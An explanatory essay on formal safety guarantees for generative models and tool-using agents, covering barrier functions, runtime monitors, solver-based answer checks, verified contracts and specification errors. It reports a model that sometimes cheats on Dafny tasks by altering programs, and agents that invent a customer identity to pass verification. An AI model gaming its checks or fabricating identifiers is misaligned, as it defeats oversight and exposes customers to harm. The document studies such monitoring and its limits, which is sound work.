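Barrier functions don't require analysis of the network, so they can be used with full-sized diffusion models. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) defines an output x as safe if h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function. For example, if x is a number that must not exceed 1, then h(x) = 1 − x.

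A diffusion model starts from random noise, which is almost always unsafe, and forcing the noise into the safe set immediately would spoil the sample. The method therefore adds an allowance ε, which is large enough to permit the initial noise and shrinks to zero by the last step. Suppose x starts at 3, so that h(x) is −2 and the allowance starts at 2. The allowance falls by 0.5 at each of four steps, so the upper limit on x falls from 3 to 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. If the model's first step would take x to 2.7, the method moves it to 2.5 instead, but it would leave a first step to 2.2 unchanged.

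The full condition also prevents a sample from approaching the limit too quickly. At each step, it requires:

h(x_new) + ε_new ≥ (1 − αΔt) × (h(x_old) + ε_old)

Here Δt is the length of a step and α is a positive constant, chosen so that αΔt is at most 1. By the theorem, the final output is safe if this condition holds at every step. The sum h(x) + ε starts at zero or above, and since 1 − αΔt is not negative, no step can take it below zero. At the end ε is zero, so h(x) is at least zero. The result holds for any network and any shape of safe set. It also holds for every sequence of random noise, because the computer draws the noise before choosing the correction.

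The method makes the smallest correction it can. If the model's own step already meets the condition, the correction u is zero. Otherwise it pushes x in the direction in which h rises fastest. Gadginmath and colleagues also give a bound on how far these corrections shift the model's distribution:

KL divergence ≤ ½ × expected total of (‖u‖² / g²) × Δt over all steps

The noise level g is high early in sampling and falls towards the end. A correction counts only a quarter as much when g is twice as large, so it is best to correct early, before the details are fixed.

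However, the bound cannot be right in general. Its proof treats each correction as a fixed shift of the random step, but the correction depends on the noise. In the example, a sample that needs correcting at all four steps ends at exactly 1. This happens with positive probability, while the original model gives any single value a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. Correcting early is still a sensible rule of thumb, and the safety theorem doesn't depend on this bound.

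The safety theorem also has a practical weakness. The exact condition is usually hard to solve for u, so the algorithm uses a linear approximation, and the researchers don't bound how much error this can build up over a whole run. The theorem therefore covers an idealised version of the algorithm, and the 100 percent success rate they report is an experimental result.

They applied the method to a diffusion model that plans how a robot arm should push a T-shaped block. The rule limited how sharply the planned path could bend on average, since jerky motion can damage motors. Over 100 episodes, the original model broke the limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the corrected one never did. Both had an average reward of 0.92. The time per sample rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a robot that updates its plan ten times a second.

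A second test used a diffusion model trained to produce solutions of the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaotic motion. Without correction, the model produced curves that had the familiar butterfly shape but didn't follow the equations. The corrected curves followed them closely, and most of the correction came in the early, noisy steps of generation.

In a third test, a ready-made generator of bedroom pictures had to include a given 50-by-70-pixel picture of a window at a fixed position. It reproduced the window each time, and sampling took about 13 percent longer. A diversity score for the rest of the picture fell from 7.35 to about 6.65, which the researchers attributed to the shared window, since fewer kinds of room go with it. They also required the lower third of the picture to be dark. The barrier method produced a believable room with dark furniture, while an older method,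 which moves the sample to the nearest allowed point at every step, left a black band across the room.

The method failed on Stable Diffusion, which samples in a compressed latent space and then decodes the result into an image. The window came out blurred and in the wrong colours. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which is not invertible. But they had applied h to the decoded image, so the window would have been correct if the theorem's condition had held at every step. More likely, the linear approximation breaks down when the correction has to pass through a complicated decoder, or no latent value decodes to that exact window.

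### A small controller for a large planner

Even if a planned path is safe, a quadcopter may not be able to follow it, because wind pushes it off course and it can't change direction instantly. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, therefore prove safety for the robot's actual movement. Verification tools for such feedback systems can handle only a few hundred neurons, and the planner may have millions, so they can't do this by verifying the planner.

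Instead, they train a small neural network that can follow many different plans. This controller has at most 100 neurons, and in most tests it has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. At each step, it receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points of the plan, then outputs a command. They then sample one plan at a time from the planner and hold it fixed. A fixed plan is a list of numbers, so the proof has to cover only the controller and the equations of motion.

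The proof uses the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at a given step, for any starting point in a chosen region and any disturbance up to a chosen size. Suppose the controller halves the robot's distance from the plan at each step, and the wind can then push the robot up to 0.1 metres. A robot that starts within 0.4 metres of the plan will be within 0.3 metres after one step, 0.25 after two and 0.225 after three. If the plan stays at least half a metre from every obstacle, the robot can't hit one.

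For a real robot, the verifier computes boxes guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the boxes avoid every obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal, the verifier certifies the plan for the whole starting region. The controller has to be small because the boxes become looser as its network gets larger. In one test with a network of three 256-neuron layers, the boxes grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

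A single certified plan would lose the planner's variety, so Nath and colleagues build a library of certified plans. For each task, the planner proposes a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. If 5 percent of the planner's proposals are close to a particular plan, drawing about 60 proposals is enough for a 95 percent chance that the library contains one of them. This assumes that there are no disturbances and that the method can certify every plan close to that one. In a test where the planner's routes sometimes passed above an obstacle and sometimes below it, a library of only two plans imitated the planner well.

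The researchers simulated a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. Of 126 plans from a diffusion model, 78.5 percent were safe when the quadcopter followed them without feedback, and 94.4 percent were safe with the small controller. For 108 plans from another type of generative planner, the figures were 68.5 and 81.5 percent. With certified plans, the researchers could prove safety from every point in the same starting region. Part of this improvement comes from selection, because the method discards any plan it can't certify. Selection mattered even more for a planner based on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. When the robot followed that planner's uncertified plans, only 16 percent of 50 trials were safe.

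Testing alone could easily have missed some dangers. In another scenario, a million random simulations of one plan produced only seven collisions, but the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected the plan. Because the boxes are larger than the true reachable set, the method also rejects some safe plans.

The proofs are slow, but they happen before the robot moves. They took one or two minutes for the planar quadcopter and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional one, whose starting position could vary by only 10 centimetres in each direction. For the planar quadcopter, checking a stored library against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds.

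Nath and colleagues also ran the method twice on a wheeled robot, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan the route from a photograph and written instructions. In one run the robot had to avoid all the food and drink on the floor, and in the other it had to drive over a burger and avoid everything else. The robot stayed within the computed boxes both times, although they had trained the controller on plans from a different kind of planner. The method can therefore work on a real machine, but two runs are too few to estimate how often real disturbances exceed the assumed limits.

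### Why geometry is easier than meaning

Apart from masking, these methods depend on small changes in an output having only small effects on its safety. If every point of a path moves by less than 10 centimetres, for example, its distance from a wall also changes by less than 10 centimetres, so a verifier can cover a whole box of paths at once, and a barrier function shows which way to move an unsafe one. The meaning of text changes much less regularly with its wording. Removing the word "not" from advice about a medicine can make the advice dangerous, while a complete rewording may leave it just as safe.

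Gadginmath and colleagues tried to get round this for images by using learned scores, from neural classifiers and CLIP, as barrier functions, but several attempts failed. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images a high safety score, so h(x) was already positive and the method made no correction. The researchers warn that with such a barrier, "the formal guarantee can hold while the intended safety property fails". The corrections could also create new errors of this kind, because they push the image in whatever direction raises the score fastest, which may be a slight change to many pixels that leaves the scene as unsafe as before.

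Masking has a different problem when a constraint concerns meaning. A mask blocks a token only if no continuation could make the full text allowed, and almost any beginning can still turn into harmless text. Suppose the pharmacy had a perfect mask against dangerous dosing advice. Its chatbot could still write "Take twelve tablets at once", because the sentence might go on "and you could die", a reasonable warning. The mask would act only after these words, by preventing the response from ending there. It might then force a continuation to which the model gave very low probability, as with the zeros in 00000. A customer who watched the answer appear word by word would already have read the dangerous part.

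Developers can sometimes replace a rule about meaning with a rule about form. The shop's delivery grammar does this by not allowing addresses in the output. It also doesn't allow explanations of why a parcel is late, so the shop would have to pass questions about delays to a person or to a model with fewer restrictions.

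## Checking answers, plans and actions against formal rules

Masks and barrier functions change an output while the model is producing it. The shop could instead check each finished output against formal rules before anyone acts on it. The guarantee then covers only the outputs that pass the check. Checking needs no access to the model's probabilities or parameters, so it also works with closed models, and the shop can replace the model without rewriting the rules.

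*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach for agents that call tools, dividing the work into specification, verification and enforcement. Engineers write a rule in a formal language, and a program checks whether the agent's plan, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies it. If it doesn't, the system might block an action, ask a staff member, or look for another way to complete the task.

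### Temporal logic on finite traces

Suppose the shop's assistant can issue refunds, and the shop wants no refund before the customer's identity is verified. In temporal logic, the rule is:

always (refund → once verify)

A trace is the list of actions the agent has taken. As in the shop's rule about reading addresses, "once" means at some point in the trace, here up to and including the current step, and the part in brackets must hold at every step. A step that isn't a refund satisfies that part automatically.

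Now suppose the agent looks up an order, refunds it, and only then checks who the customer is:

| Step | Action | Is it a refund? | Verified by now? | Part in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lookup | no | no | true |
| 2 | refund | yes | no | false |
| 3 | verify | no | yes | true |

The trace breaks the rule at step 2, where the refund comes before verification. For a safety property, "lookup, refund" is called a bad prefix because no later step, including the verification at step 3, can repair the violation. A program that checks each action before it runs can therefore block the refund.

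Classical temporal logic describes runs that never end, and some formulas change meaning when the trace is finite. "Next email" is false at the last action of a finite trace because no step follows it. If the shop requires a confirmation email immediately after every refund, a trace that ends with a refund breaks the rule. "Eventually" can be decided once a conversation is over, because the customer either reached a human or didn't. Dantas and colleagues call any temporal formula about a plan a safety property, so their term includes requirements like these.

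The exact wording of a formula also affects which conversations it accepts. An engineer might write the refund rule as "(not refund) until verify". The standard definition of "until" requires the second event to happen at some point, so this version rejects a conversation in which a customer asks about a delivery and leaves. The version with "once" accepts that conversation.

A program needs very little memory to check the refund rule. It can use a finite automaton with three states, "unverified", "verified" and "violated". The automaton starts in "unverified", where a verify action moves it to "verified" and a refund moves it to "violated". In every other case, the state doesn't change.

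"Every other action" includes some the shop would want to stop. If the agent can also issue store credit, it could look up an order and credit its full value to a stranger. The trace "lookup, store credit" contains no refund, so it satisfies the rule at every step. The shop could add store credit to the rule, but someone would have to remember to do the same for gift cards and for every tool added later. A safer rule lists the harmless actions and requires verification before anything else:

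always (not (lookup or verify) → once verify)

Under the stricter rule, unverified customers cannot use a new tool until someone classifies it as harmless. This blocks some useful actions at first, such as telling a visitor the opening hours, but forgetting to list a tool leads to a refusal instead of a loss. The rule still covers only logged actions, not their effects in the world.

### Monitors that check each action

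A runtime monitor checks each action against formal rules while the system runs and can block any that break them. A language model doesn't execute anything itself. In the arrangement that Kamath and colleagues describe, a program called the runtime extracts any tool call from the model's text, passes it to the tool and adds the tool's output to the model's next prompt. A monitor can therefore intercept the call before it reaches the tool.

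*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The shop's rule might be:

- Trigger: the agent calls the refund tool.
- Condition: the customer is unverified, or the amount is over £100.
- Response: ask a member of staff to confirm.

The designers applied AgentSpec to agents that write code, agents that act in physical environments, and self-driving cars. Dantas and colleagues report that it prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions by the code agents, removed all hazardous actions in the physical environments, and achieved full compliance in driving. Checking a rule took milliseconds. These results depend on the rules as well as the monitor, since even a perfect monitor will let through an unsafe action that no rule covers. A rule's response also matters, because AgentSpec lets a rule make the agent re-examine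 its own action, which returns the decision to the unverified model.

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, translates temporal rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to check each tool call against them as the model generates it. If a call would break a rule, the system generates a compliant one instead. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. The performance gain is plausible because an agent given a permitted alternative can continue with the task.

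Another kind of monitor estimates how likely a violation is. ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues also review, learns from past runs how often each situation leads to each of the others. Suppose half the runs that reach the current situation stay safe, and the other half move to a situation from which 40 percent end in a violation. The estimated risk is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, and the monitor warns if this exceeds a chosen threshold. In driving tests, ProbGuard warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 percent while the agents completed 80 percent of their tasks. The estimates assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones, so they could be wrong if the agent uses a new model or tool.

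A monitor that checks single actions has trouble enforcing obligations. If the shop requires that every payment is eventually followed by a shipment, the monitor can't check at the moment of payment whether the shipment will follow. It could block all payments or allow them all, but neither would enforce the rule.

### Checking a plan before it runs

If the agent writes out its whole plan before acting, a checker can treat the plan as a finished trace. It would accept "verify, charge, ship" and reject "verify, charge". But most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so the checker has no complete plan to check.

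Developers can still check the workflow, a graph of the steps an agent may take and their allowed order. AgentProof, another tool in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, combines this graph with an automaton for the rule and searches for a path that leads to a violation. Suppose the shop's workflow has two routes from lookup to refund, one through verify and the other through a complaint form. The checker starts with the pair (lookup, unverified) and follows every arrow. The second route leads through (complaint, unverified) to (refund, violated), so the checker rejects the workflow and can show the developer the faulty path.

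This search is fast because the number of pairs is limited. A workflow with 5,000 steps and a rule with three states give at most 15,000 pairs, and AgentProof takes less than a second on graphs of that size. In tests on 18 workflows, it found that 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent failed a policy requiring human involvement. A workflow that passes can't break the rule on any path in the graph, but the proof doesn't apply to an agent that can act outside the graph.

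Before deployment, the system in *VeriGuard* (2025) writes a behavioural policy as program code and verifies it against formal contracts. The verified policy then checks the agent's actions at runtime. The shop's policy might be a function that receives a proposed action and the conversation so far, and returns "allow" or "block". The proof would cover every input to this function, so the agent could still improvise. Of the systems they survey, Dantas and colleagues consider this one the closest to combining strong guarantees with plans made on the fly, but they note that the policy has to be finite and written beforehand.

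In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) describe a way to verify small pieces of a robot's plan once and then combine them freely. A language model writes short programs for the robot, and their method converts each one into an automaton and verifies it against the safety specifications. They proved that any combination of the verified programs also satisfies the specifications. They then used the verification results to train the model, which became 30 percent more likely to write programs that met the specifications. Training took half as long as with full programs because the model only had to learn safe pieces.

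For the refund rule, such a result requires a proof that each program never reaches "violated", whether it starts in "unverified" or "verified". Programs can then run in any sequence without breaking the rule, because each one ends in a state that the next program's proof covers. A program that only issues a refund fails this test, because it might start with an unverified customer. A rule of at most one refund per order is harder to satisfy. A program that issues one refund obeys the rule when run alone but breaks it when run twice on the same order, so a proof that assumes no earlier refund would not carry over to combinations.

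### Checking answers with a solver

The assistant can also cause harm without calling a tool. If it tells a customer she can get a refund on a parcel delivered 40 days ago when the policy allows only 30, the trace contains no forbidden action. To catch this error, the shop has to check the meaning of the answer.

Amazon Web Services offers this kind of check in its Bedrock cloud service, under the name Automated Reasoning checks. The customer supplies a policy document of up to 80,000 tokens in ordinary language, and the service compares answers with rules derived from it. It also checks the user's prompt for ambiguity.

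The logic behind such a check is fairly simple. Suppose the shop's policy becomes this formula:

refund_allowed ↔ (days ≤ 30 and verified)

The double arrow means that both sides are true or both are false. The customer's question supplies facts, such as days = 40, and the answer supplies a claim, here refund_allowed. A solver then runs two searches. The first looks for values of the variables that satisfy the policy, the facts and the claim together. If none exist, the answer contradicts the policy. The second replaces the claim with its negation. If no values satisfy this version, the claim follows from the policy and the facts.

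| Facts from the conversation | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict on "You can have a refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days, verified | no | yes | contradicts the policy |
| 10 days, verified | yes | no | follows from the policy |
| 10 days, verification not mentioned | yes | yes | undecided |

The verdict in the last row is useful because a confident answer may rely on a fact nobody has established. The assistant could respond by asking the customer to verify her identity. If neither search has a solution, the facts conflict with each other or with the policy, and the answer needs review before anyone relies on it.

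The solver's verdict is certain only for the formulas, and the policy or the answer may have been translated into them wrongly. The check also can't test a claim for which the policy has no variable. If the assistant adds "and we'll send you a £20 voucher", the check misses the promise because nothing in the formula concerns vouchers, just as the refund rule missed store credit. The verdict also depends on the stated facts being true. If the customer says her parcel came ten days ago when it came forty days ago, the refund will pass the check.

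### Contracts on each call to the model

Many agents are ordinary programs that call a language model at certain points. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, attach a contract to each call. A contract consists of a precondition, which the inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which the output must meet. A planning model writes the agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proposes the contracts. The user supplies the overall specification. Each call then works as follows:

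1. The program sends the prompt to the model and tests the output against the postcondition.
2. If the output fails, the program adds the failed conditions to the prompt and tries again, up to five attempts in total.
3. If every attempt fails, it runs a fallback, a piece of ordinary code that Dafny has proved to meet the postcondition.

Suppose the shop asks a model to propose a refund, and the postcondition requires an amount between zero and the price paid. For a £50 order, the model proposes £75 five times. The fallback returns min(max(0, y), p) for a proposed amount y and price p, so it cuts the refund to £50.

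The proof has two cases. If the program returns a model output, that output has just passed an exact test of the postcondition. Otherwise it returns the fallback's output, which has been proved to meet the postcondition. Neither case depends on the model's parameters, so the contract still holds if the shop retrains or replaces the model. When Dafny verifies the rest of the program, it can treat the call as returning any value the contract allows, so it can prove, without analysing the neural network, that the program never pays out more than the price. The £50 refund may still be wrong, because the customer might not be entitled to one.

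The simplest method for constraining generation redraws forbidden responses until one passes, which can take an unlimited number of attempts. The fallback avoids this problem, but an agent that always used it would be safe and almost useless. When they can access a model's parameters, Banerjee and colleagues therefore train it to meet its contracts more often.

One of their examples shows how proof and training can work separately. The task is to recover a formula from noisy data, given that its value must be at least √x for x above 1 and at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1. The planning model first proposed a straight line, ax + b, with a and b between 0 and 1, which the verifier rejected because some of these lines fall below the limits. It accepted a × x^d with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, since every such curve meets the limits. Training could then set a and d anywhere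 in those ranges without invalidating the proof, and it found a = 1.11 and d = 0.503. The true formula was √(1.23x), which corresponds to a ≈ 1.109 and d = 0.5.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add annotations to Dafny programs so that the verifier could prove them correct. Models sometimes cheat at this task by changing the program itself. On the HumanEvalDafny benchmark, 8.1 percent of the unguarded model's outputs broke the rules in this or some other way. The contract required the output to parse in Dafny and to match the original program apart from annotations. If it didn't, the fallback returned the original program unchanged. With the contract, no outputs broke the rules. The share of programs verified without illegitimate changes rose from 73.7 to 97.0 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for an existing agent built for this task. The average time per program rose from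 9.8 to 18.2 seconds.

The guarantee depends on several trusted parts, including the user's checking functions, the stated facts about library functions, and the tool that converts Dafny into Python. A program must also be able to compute each postcondition from a single output. It can do this for "The refund doesn't exceed the price", but checking the shop's wish never to humiliate a customer would again require a learned judge.

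### The verifier tax

Blocking a bad action doesn't complete the customer's task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents succeed without breaking a rule. They ran 2,970 conversations with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, using 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer.

In the simplest design, the system executed every tool call immediately. In the safety design, the same model also planned each step and reviewed each proposed action against the written policy. If the review rejected an action, the agent could revise it, up to three attempts in all. The study calls this reviewer a verifier, but it is a prompted language model that doesn't produce proofs, so the results don't directly measure how well formal monitors work.

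The reviewer stopped 94.1 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant actions in the retail tasks. But the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly and without a violation, was below 5 percent in most settings. The table compares the two designs.

| Model and tasks | Success: no reviewer / reviewer | Safe success: no reviewer / reviewer | Tokens used with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 23.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
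| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 21.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 25.3% | 0.7% / 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 5.5% | 2.6% / 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

Dantas and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the gap between blocked actions and safe success, and they list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate). The table doesn't support this finding, because safe success was already close to zero without a reviewer and adding one never lowered it. Sah and colleagues use the term for the extra conversation and computation, which the last column clearly shows.

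Most violations in the retail tasks involved identifiers that the agent had made up. In one conversation, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to give personal details. The agent called the identity lookup with the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. The simulated database accepted this, and the agent completed the task. This happened in the design without a reviewer, where nothing had been blocked, so it doesn't fit Dantas and colleagues' explanation that agents invent identifiers to get around blocked actions.

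A reviewer might not have helped, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The 94.1 percent figure probably excludes such lookups, since the study also reports fabricated or untraceable identifiers in 93.7 percent of this model's retail conversations. The temporal rule would have failed too, because in the log a successful identity check comes before the account change, as the rule requires.

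Sah and colleagues propose "strict grounding gates", which would reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. For the shop, the additional rule might be:

always (verify(d) → once customer_gave(d))

Here d stands for the details used in the check. The monitor has to search the customer's messages as well as earlier tool results, because the first identifier in a conversation usually comes from the customer. The study's definition of a violation is less clear on this point, because it includes identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state". If the audit program applied these words literally, it may have counted some details that customers typed themselves as violations, which would make safe success look rarer than it was.

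The study also reports that agents recover poorly after a rejection. However, conversations with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for those with neither, so the rejections can't account for most of the failures. The near-zero recovery rate reported for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is based on just three safety rejections.

Dantas and colleagues give the verifier-tax finding their lowest certainty rating, Very Low, meaning that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Using a rating system adapted from GRADE in medicine, they rated seven of their nine main claims Very Low and the other two Moderate. They gave this claim a low rating because it comes from a single study, in a narrow setting, without confidence intervals. The last criticism is only partly fair, since Sah and colleagues give standard errors for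 the success rates, though not for the 94.1 percent.

The survey itself has weaknesses. It followed PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, but only one reviewer selected its 38 studies from the 71 distinct records found in six databases in May 2026. Three of its authors later repeated the search and screened 37 records. They agreed well with each other, but they found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed and judged that three of the included studies didn't meet its criteria.

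Nobody had independently replicated the figures by the time of the survey. Dantas and colleagues mention two other benchmarks with a similar pattern. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40 percent of its tasks while obeying every safety constraint, but no monitor was blocking its actions. In the other, an agent designed for safety came much closer than ordinary agents to being both safe and successful.

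Results with formal checks are more encouraging. Banerjee and colleagues tested the small model Qwen3-8B on a related benchmark, τ²-bench, and checked every tool call against Agent-C's rules. Their agents completed 53.6 percent of the retail tasks and 52.6 percent of the airline tasks, with no violations. Agents developed by the same method without the rules completed 49.4 and 44.7 percent, and broke rules in 10.3 and 25.5 percent of conversations. The airline test had only about 38 tasks, so the improvement there was three tasks.

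These success rates are about ten times the highest safe success rate that Sah and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different models and defined violations differently. Dantas and colleagues judge that Agent-C only partly addresses made-up credentials, and that the six other systems they compared don't address them at all. An agent that passed all of Agent-C's checks might therefore still have verified a customer using a made-up name such as John Doe.

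## Does the formal specification say what was meant?

The agent that looked up an invented customer called John Doe would have satisfied the shop's temporal rule, although the shop meant the rule to require a check on the person making the request. A proof that the agent always obeys the rule would be correct but would not protect anyone's account. The first premise of the safety argument is false here because the specification doesn't match what its writers meant.

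### Four kinds of mistake

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot must never recommend more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, the usual maximum for an adult, unless a pharmacist has approved it. The correct formula is:

always (daily_dose > 4 → once approved)

An engineer could mistranslate the requirement by writing "eventually" instead of "once". The chatbot could then give the advice and obtain approval afterwards. A verifier would accept either formula because both are grammatical.

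A correct translation can still miss a case. If daily_dose counts only tablets, the chatbot could recommend the full 4 grams in tablets together with a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. The formula matches the original sentence, but whoever wrote the sentence hadn't thought of cold remedies.

A formula can also hold trivially. If the software records doses in grams and the engineer writes the limit in milligrams, the condition becomes daily_dose > 4000. No recorded dose is that large, so the "if" part is never true and the rule holds whatever the chatbot recommends. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The stop-sign detector that never outputs "yes" would have the same effect.

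Finally, the requirement may contain a vague term, as in "never harm a customer". A customer might ask what her new medicine is for, when doctors mostly prescribe it for advanced cancer. Some pharmacists would consider a direct answer harmful, and others would consider an evasive one worse. An engineer can look up the paracetamol limit but not the right answer to this disagreement, and the formula still has to classify each reply as harmful or not.

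### How well language models translate

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate plain-language requirements into it. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck of the whole field and report that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations were semantically correct on *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests planning puzzles instead of safety rules. A model reads a description of a puzzle and writes it in PDDL, the standard input language for planning programs, listing the objects, the starting state and the goal.

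In one type of puzzle, a robot arm stacks blocks. If block A is on block B and the task is to invert the stack, the goal should be "B is on A". If a model writes "A is on B" instead, the file is still valid, and a planner solves it with a plan of zero steps because A is already on B. Zuo and colleagues therefore measured correctness separately. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1 percent were readable, 94.4 percent were solvable and 24.8 percent were correct. The 34.2 percent figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model that they had trained further on examples from the benchmark.

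Comparing the text of two specifications is not enough to judge correctness, because different texts can describe the same goal. With only two blocks, "B is on A" describes the same final state as "B is on A, A is on the table and nothing is on B". The benchmark's algorithm adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, represents each file as a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether the two graphs match.

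The scores were low partly because the models often declared types for the objects, such as "ball" or "room", although the puzzle definitions they received had no types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations, so misunderstanding doesn't explain all the errors. The models are also old. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner and none for GPT-3.5. Solving a puzzle is a different skill from translating one, but the 2024 figures are probably a poor guide to current models.

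Newer models did much better on an easier version of the task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of their company, Filuta AI. Most of these employees had no experience with PDDL. The models received the definitions and the list of objects and only had to write the goal. Between 92 and 96 percent of the responses were correct.

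Half of the 90 goals had no correct formula, for example because the definitions lacked a term for what the writer wanted, and the correct response was to report this. Across the six models, 18 of roughly 33 errors were formulas for goals that couldn't be expressed. An earlier prompt produced many more of these errors, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by adding examples of why a goal might be inexpressible. This error is especially worrying for safety rules, because a model asked to formalise "harm" may return a neat formula when it should report that the concept can't be expressed.

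Even with a 96 percent success rate, the translations need a lot of checking. If a model translated twenty safety rules at the success rates in this study, and its errors were independent, it would have a 19 to 44 percent chance of getting all twenty right.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) studies whether automatic checks can find such errors. The system accepts a file only if it is readable, fits the definitions, has a plan that a separate validator confirms, and matches the description according to a language model. A rejected file goes back for up to two repairs. The researchers then compared the results with reference files that the system had not been given.

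Many accepted files did not match the references, especially for puzzles involving time or numbers. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, but Rosa and colleagues report the same pattern for the 2026 models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some mismatches may be harmless, since for many puzzles the comparison could not recognise that two different descriptions specified the same problem.

### Testing specifications on examples

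A PDDL file describes one situation, whereas a program specification, like a safety rule, has to cover every input. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to write specifications for the 164 short Python functions in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. For each function, the model received a description and the code, and had to write a formula relating each input to its permitted outputs in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs.

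One function sorts the elements at every third position of a list. Its specification requires that the output contain the same elements as the input, that the elements at every third position be in order, and that the other positions stay unchanged. It doesn't specify a sorting method.

Their evaluation method, COINS, tests each formula on examples:

1. The formula must compile.
2. A language model must prove that the formula accepts one correct pair of input and output.
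3. It must do the same for all the correct pairs, about 756 per function on average.
4. It then receives ten incorrect pairs, which come from damaged copies of the code, for instance with a plus sign changed to a minus. If it can prove that the formula accepts one of them, the formula is too permissive and fails.

Rocq checks every proof, so a false proof cannot count. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs for all the results in this table.

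| Author of the specifications | Compiled | Passed every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% |

The researchers also wrote and reviewed their own specification for every function, and only 30.5 percent of those passed. Most of them are presumably correct, so the low pass rate mainly reflects how hard the proofs are. Because a proof can fail when the specification is wrong or when the prover is weak, Gemini's 28 percent is a poor estimate of how often its specifications were right, though the ranking of the models is still informative.

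Yang and colleagues conclude that the models got Rocq's syntax wrong more often than the intended behaviour. This isn't clear for Gemini. 36 of its specifications failed to compile, while another 82 compiled but failed later, and the test can't distinguish between the possible causes of those later failures. Compilation errors are harmless because the engineer finds out immediately.

Claude 4.5 Opus made a less obvious mistake with a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. Its formula required every occurrence of the result to come no later than any string of the same length. In the list ["a", "a"], the result "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, and position 1 is later than position 0, so no output satisfies the formula. An engineer would probably discover this error too, because a correct program would fail verification, which would not happen with a formula that permits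 too much.

The fourth stage should catch permissive formulas, but it didn't eliminate any. The researchers suggest that a formula that passes all the correct examples is usually also precise. That may be true of simple functions, but the test was fairly weak. Each function had only ten incorrect pairs, and when the model judged that the formula rejected a pair, the procedure accepted this without proof.

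### Why optimisation makes small errors worse

A specification with a small gap may work well until a person or program starts searching for outputs that satisfy it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law, in its general form, is that a measure becomes less reliable when people or programs optimise for it.

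Imagine that 90 percent of the chatbot's draft answers are harmless, that a checker blocks nearly all the others, and that one draft in 10,000 is harmful but passes. If the pharmacy sends the first draft that passes, about one answer in 9,000 is harmful. Now suppose it generates n passing drafts and sends the one with the highest predicted customer rating. Customers in pain may like generous doses, so assume that a harmful draft always gets the highest rating. The chance of sending one is:

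1 − (1 − 1/9,001)ⁿ

This is 0.01 percent for one draft, 1.1 percent for a hundred and 67 percent for ten thousand, all with the same checker. Training the model on ratings and the checker's verdicts can have a similar effect, because it makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass the checker and please customers.

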